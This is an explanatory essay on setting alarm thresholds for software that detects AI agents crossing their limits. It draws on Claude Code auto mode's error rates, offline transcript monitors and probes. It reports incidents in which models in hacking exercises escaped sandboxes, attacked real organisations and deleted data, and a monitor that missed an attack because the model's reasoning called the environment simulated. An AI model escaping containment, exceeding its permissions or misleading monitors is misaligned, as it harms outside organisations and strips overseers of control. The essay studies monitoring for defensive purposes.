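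An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) supports the same idea. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice from a computer. Slightly reducing the computer's false alarms made no clear difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied software reminders to 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. This suggests that combining related alerts and dropping repeats could help, although the study didn't test that directly, and visits with many reminders probably involve more complicated patients. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes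 waiting for a calculated time before acting on a signal, instead of responding to every signal or to none. But waiting gives a real danger more time, as it does for the impala.

A heart rate that is alarming in one patient may be normal in another. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reports a finding by Bi and colleagues that training nurses to manage alarms, including setting them for individual patients, reduced both alarm fatigue and false alarms. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* reports a pilot project that tried a weaker version of this remedy, in which one intensive care unit changed its default settings and gave its nurses standard training. Surveys of 24 nurses before and after the project suggested that it did not solve the problem.

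Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs using an imperfect computer aid. Students who learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even when their trust wasn't warranted. An explanation can therefore get people to heed an alarm again without making the alarm more accurate. Explanations are more useful if they give people something to check, such as which room the smoke is in.

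A team that can properly check only 100 alerts a day can cap its workload by ranking cases by how probable danger is and sending only the top 100 for review. This assumes that all the dangers are about equally harmful. On Axelsson's network, the cap would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. The argument for a cap comes from arithmetic more than from trials, and it applies equally to people who review alerts about AI systems. If the hundredth alert still has a probability of danger well above C/H, the team should hire more reviewers, and if it is below C/H, the team should check fewer alerts. Either way, reviewers should look at a few random cases from below the cutoff, since otherwise they may never learn what they are missing.

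## Choosing thresholds for detectors of boundary violations in AI systems

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites. A company may have thousands of agents working at once, far more than people can watch, so it relies on software to spot the ones that go wrong. Whoever sets the software's threshold must balance false alarms against missed violations, as an impala must when deciding whether to flee from a possible lion, but agents go wrong much less often than impalas meet lions.

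The software looks for *boundary violations*, which are actions or flows of information across a limit that an agent's developer or user has set. For example, an agent might use a password nobody gave it, break into another organisation's computers, or leave its sealed test environment (*sandbox*). The evaluation group METR (2026) rates incidents by "overreach", meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. A detector should also catch agents that cross a limit unknowingly, since deleting a database by mistake does as much damage as deleting it on purpose.

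Many violations look like ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), and it tried to delete branches on a shared server. Another user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Both commands would have been fine with permission, so a detector has to judge what the user agreed to as well as what the command does.

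### What a miss can cost

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and find a secret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models doing these exercises attacked real organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

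Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried and failed to abandon the exercise, then took control of an outside organisation's machine.

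The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A review months later can't undo a break-in, so in the threshold rule e, the fraction of the harm that a response averts, is very small. A detector that stops a command before it runs averts much more of the harm, which justifies a lower threshold.

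H, the average harm per violation, is hard to estimate from four cases. All four models were still trying to solve their exercises, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. An agent with the same skills and a different goal could do far more damage, so H may depend mostly on rare cases that haven't happened yet.

### Critch's measure of leakage

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed a general measure of boundary violations in *Defining boundaries as directed Markov blankets* (2022). He divides the world into the inside of a system, its boundary and everything outside. The boundary has an active part, through which the inside affects the outside, and a passive part, through which the outside affects the inside. For an agent in a sandbox, these could be its permitted outgoing and incoming connections. The boundary is perfect if all influence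 passes through it.

Critch measures outward leakage, or *exfiltration*, at each moment as

I(next state of the outside and passive boundary ; present inside | present boundary and outside)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given". The expression measures how much knowing the present state of the inside improves a prediction of what happens outside next, when the present states of the boundary and the outside are already known. It is zero if the agent can act only through its permitted connections and greater than zero if it has found another way out. *Infiltration* is the same measure with inside and outside swapped.

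This is far from a working detector. Calculating it requires a joint probability distribution over the states of the agent, the sandbox and the internet, which nobody has. It is also an average over everything that might happen, but a detector has to judge individual commands.

The measure also depends on where someone draws the boundary. All the traffic in the four incidents was leakage if the boundary is where Anthropic's testers meant it to be, with no internet connection, but none of it was if the boundary is where the misconfigured network put it, because the traffic then went through a permitted channel. Bits are also a poor guide to harm, because a command that wipes a database can be a few dozen characters long, while a harmless download can be several gigabytes.

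Critch's definition suggests that violations should be easy to detect at boundaries that legitimate work seldom crosses. If a sandbox should have no outgoing traffic, a single unexplained connection is nearly conclusive evidence of a violation, and no language model has to work out what the user meant. Developers can therefore raise d′ by designing boundaries of this kind.

### The detectors in use

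Claude Code's auto mode is a classifier that checks actions before they happen. Reading files and editing them within the user's project go ahead unchecked, because they can do little lasting harm. Most other commands go to a quick filter, a language model that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a slower check, where the model reasons before deciding. If auto mode blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

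Other monitors read transcripts, including the reasoning an agent writes as it plans. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes using one advanced model to watch another as typical. Some of these monitors work live and can stop an agent, while offline monitors read the transcript later.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes those numbers anyway.

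### Published error rates

Anthropic measured auto mode's false alarms on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions. It measured correct detections on 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to exfiltrate data.

Researchers at HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich tested auto mode separately. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that they built 128 scenarios from four routine tasks, varying how precisely the user specified the request, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Of the agent's 253 actions, 142 were violations.

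In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used probes to detect deceptive answers from an open-weight model, rather than boundary violations. They set the threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary chat.

| Detector and test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
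| Auto mode, quick filter only, 52 real cases | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.9 |
| Auto mode, both stages, 52 real cases | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 |
| Auto mode, both stages, 1,000 artificial leaks | 94.3% | 0.4% | 4.2 |
| Auto mode, 253 actions in the university test | 19% | 19.8% | 0 |
| Probe for deception | 95–99% | 1% | 4.0–4.7 |

The last column assumes bell curves of equal spread. In the university test, 56% of actions were violations. In the other tests, the hits and false alarms come from separate sets of cases, so those tests have no base rate of their own.

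Auto mode's slower check catches more cases than raising the quick filter's threshold would at the same false alarm rate. If Anthropic had used only the quick filter and raised its threshold until false alarms fell to 0.4%, it would have caught about 59% of the 52 cases instead of 83%.

The two stages together missed 17% of the 52 cases (95% confidence interval about 9% to 30%). The true miss rate may be higher, because the test included only cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, and so left out violations that nobody noticed.

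In the university test, auto mode blocked harmless actions about as often as violations, which is no better than chance. Some of the misses were probably file edits that auto mode never checks. The scenarios were also deliberately ambiguous about what the user had approved, and judging approval seems to be the classifier's main weakness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A developer therefore can't assume that a d′ measured on one set of cases will hold for another.

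Anthropic's classifiers for harmful requests have reached lower false-alarm rates. In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that theirs cut the success rate of artificial attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In January 2026, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues described a version that also uses probes and refuses 0.05% of traffic. But these classifiers look for requests about a few dangerous subjects, which is easier than judging whether a user meant to allow a deletion.

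Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request that the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect from alarm fatigue.

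The testers had nothing of their own at stake and may have been less careful than usual. The study reports no false-alarm rates, and a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It shows that adding a person's judgement to the classifier's would have helped little. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused only six, so the two together would have caught 89.6%.

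These figures can also show whether auto mode's slower check is worth having. With it, the system misses about 10 more of every 100 violations but raises about 8 fewer false alarms per 100 harmless commands. If one command in 100,000 is a violation, the slower check is worthwhile as long as a miss does less than about 78,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm usually leads to one retry. If a retry takes five seconds, 78,000 of them take about 108 hours, and leaking a customer database could easily do more harm than losing that much time. Anthropic has since told the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, which amounts to a lower threshold where H is largest.

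### How the detectors would have done in the incidents

Anthropic ran several of its detectors on the transcripts of three of the incidents. None of these detectors had been running at the time.

| Model | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, probably too few to notice |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
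| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. For the internal research model, only the reasoning revealed the attack. It would be sensible to run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't, since each catches an incident that the other would miss.

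Auto mode's 7% block rate for the internal research model is better than it looks. If the blocks had been evenly spaced, the session would have reached the limit of 20 after about 290 actions, and a person would have had to step in. The model was still attacking long after that many actions. But the blocks may have come at the wrong points in the session, and Anthropic doesn't count this incident among those that auto mode would have stopped.

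Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which prevent customers from using Claude for hacking, flagged more than 40% of the steps in every transcript. A single flag ends a session, so the classifiers would have stopped all three attacks. However, they triggered on the instructions, before the models had done anything, and flagged many steps that the models took while still attacking the intended target. They were nearly useless as detectors of boundary violations. They would have ended a properly contained exercise just as fast, which is why Anthropic leaves them off during these tests.

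After the incidents, Anthropic built a live detector for attempts to escape a sandbox, and reports that it reliably catches the behaviour in these transcripts. That is encouraging, but the transcripts are an easy test because the incidents prompted the detector's design.

### One score, three thresholds

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are violations. A detector with a d′ of 4, close to the better results above, scores each action. A missed violation costs 100,000 units. The company is considering three responses to a high score: an automatic second check (1 unit), a review by a person (100 units), or halting the agent and abandoning its work (10,000 units). The table applies the criterion formula to each response separately, assuming it is the only one available and always prevents the harm.

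| Response | Criterion | Chance of a violation at the threshold | Violations caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic second check | 2.00 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.8 | 22,750 |
| Human review | 3.15 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.0 | 810 |
| Halting the agent | 4.33 | 1 in 10 | 3.7 | 7.5 |

With no detector, the company would lose a million units a day. The automatic check reduces the loss to about 46,000, human review to 280,000 and halting to 740,000.

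One threshold can't work for all three. If the company halted every agent that scored above 2, it would lose about 228 million units a day, over 200 times as much as with no detector. If it ran the automatic check only on agents that scored above 4.33, it would save about 23,000 units of checking but miss six of the ten violations, and so lose about 630,000 units a day.

The responses can also work in sequence. If the automatic check supplies independent evidence with a d′ of 2, and people see its result, they can catch about 8.9 violations while reviewing roughly 550 harmless actions. That is better than human review alone on both counts. The improvement will be smaller if the check is a similar language model that makes similar mistakes.

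Auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be low enough for the automatic check, where 2.3% is acceptable. It is about five times too high for human review and over 500 times too high for halting. A detector for halting would be difficult to test. Its best threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.00075%, and by the 3/n rule a developer would need about 400,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to be confident that the true rate was no higher. There is also little reason to trust a bell curve more than four standard deviations from its centre.

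Staffing may set a stricter limit than the formula does. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's offline monitoring passes about 50 transcripts a week to people. In the example, a team that could review only seven actions a day would catch about three of the ten violations. Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct automated flags of flawed training environments as false alarms. If reviewers recognise only half of the violations they see, e is 0.5 and the evidence needed to justify a review doubles.

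### Where the comparison with the body breaks down

The example assumes that one action in 100,000 is a violation, but nobody knows the real figure. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. It then found a fourth incident, involving one run, among transcripts the search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, which puts the rate at seven runs in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. The rates differ because the later scan included many transcripts with little chance of a violation. With a d′ of 4, switching from one base rate to the other moves the best criterion by two standard deviations.

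Even a tenfold error in the estimated number of violations changes how many reviewers the company needs. If there were really 100 violations a day in the example, the company should review about 5,000 harmless actions to catch 92 of them, but if there were only one, it should review about 100 harmless actions.

A poor detector also makes violations look rarer than they are. Suppose the company estimates the base rate from the violations it catches by halting agents. It catches 3.7 of the ten, concludes there were only 3.7, and raises its threshold, so it catches even fewer. This repeats until the number caught settles at about 2.5. Nesse's loop for panic runs the other way, with each alarm counting as evidence of danger.

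METR has raised doubts of this kind about Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the company was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because the safeguards were good. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, and examples missing from the public version made them think the monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

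The base rate of violations also changes with every new model, whereas impalas face much the same danger from lions for thousands of generations. In simulated tasks that an agent could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These tests were designed to provoke violations, so the rates in ordinary use should be far lower, but a threshold that suited Mythos 5 could be badly wrong for its successor.

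Detectability can change too. AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If d′ fell from 4 to 3 in the example, human review at its new best threshold would catch 4.9 violations instead of 8.0, and reviewers would have 1,200 false alarms a day instead of 810. A monitored system may also adapt to its detector, as pathogens do when they evolve to resemble their host.

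Copies of a model tend to make the same mistake. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs all mistook the same real company for the target. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated that August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. An average of ten violations a day could therefore mean none for months and then a thousand in an afternoon. Copies of the detector would also tend to miss the same violations, so running more of them adds little evidence.

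The threshold rule minimises average loss, which makes sense for natural selection because a population survives the death of one impala. That reasoning doesn't apply to a loss that nobody can recover from. Suppose that, in the example, one in 10,000 missed violations caused an irreversible disaster. Human review misses about two violations a day, so the chance of disaster would be 7% each year. The automatic check misses fewer, so the chance would be 0.8%. A much larger H in the formula could allow for this, but its value would be little more than a guess.

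No process like selection has tuned these detectors. Selection shaped the fever threshold through the deaths of an enormous number of animals, from infection or from their own defences, while auto mode has 52 real cases and a few published incidents to draw on. Designers therefore can't infer that a detector's threshold is probably about right from how long it has lasted, and have to show it with cases they didn't use to build the detector.

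The developer also loses work and computing time to every false alarm, but may bear only part of the harm from a miss. An impala that is too slow to run is itself eaten, whereas in all four of Anthropic's incidents the victims were other organisations. In that case, a threshold that suits the developer will be too high for everyone else, which is a reason for regulators or customers to ask for the error rates.

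### Sensitive or sparing thresholds

The case for low thresholds is strongest when the response is automatic and the agent can continue afterwards. After a false alarm in auto mode, the agent usually just has to retry, so even thousands a day would be tolerable. A low threshold also gives developers more borderline cases to learn from, which is valuable when the base rate is unknown and the next model will behave differently. If the estimate of H is a hundred times too low, a low threshold limits the damage.

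One argument for thresholds that produce fewer alarms is that users turn off checks that interrupt them too often. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either done that or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. These users ended up with less protection than a less intrusive system would have given them, like households that remove the battery from a smoke detector. Halting an agent needlessly can also waste hours of work, and if this happened often, developers would have a strong incentive to turn the detector off before important jobs.

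Much of this disagreement disappears once people say which response they mean, because a low threshold for automatic checks is compatible with a high one for halting. How disruptive a response is also depends on where the agent is working. Anthropic's new sandbox detector blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person after a single flag. In a test, ending the task wastes one run, so a low threshold for all three responses is reasonable. The same rule would be far too disruptive for a customer's agent halfway through a week's work.

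The hardest cases are actions that could do irreversible harm and that an automatic check can't settle. The agent can wait for a person's approval, which delays the action but prevents the harm if the person is paying attention. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Its figures suggest that people review more carefully when the question seems worth their time. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents for approval.
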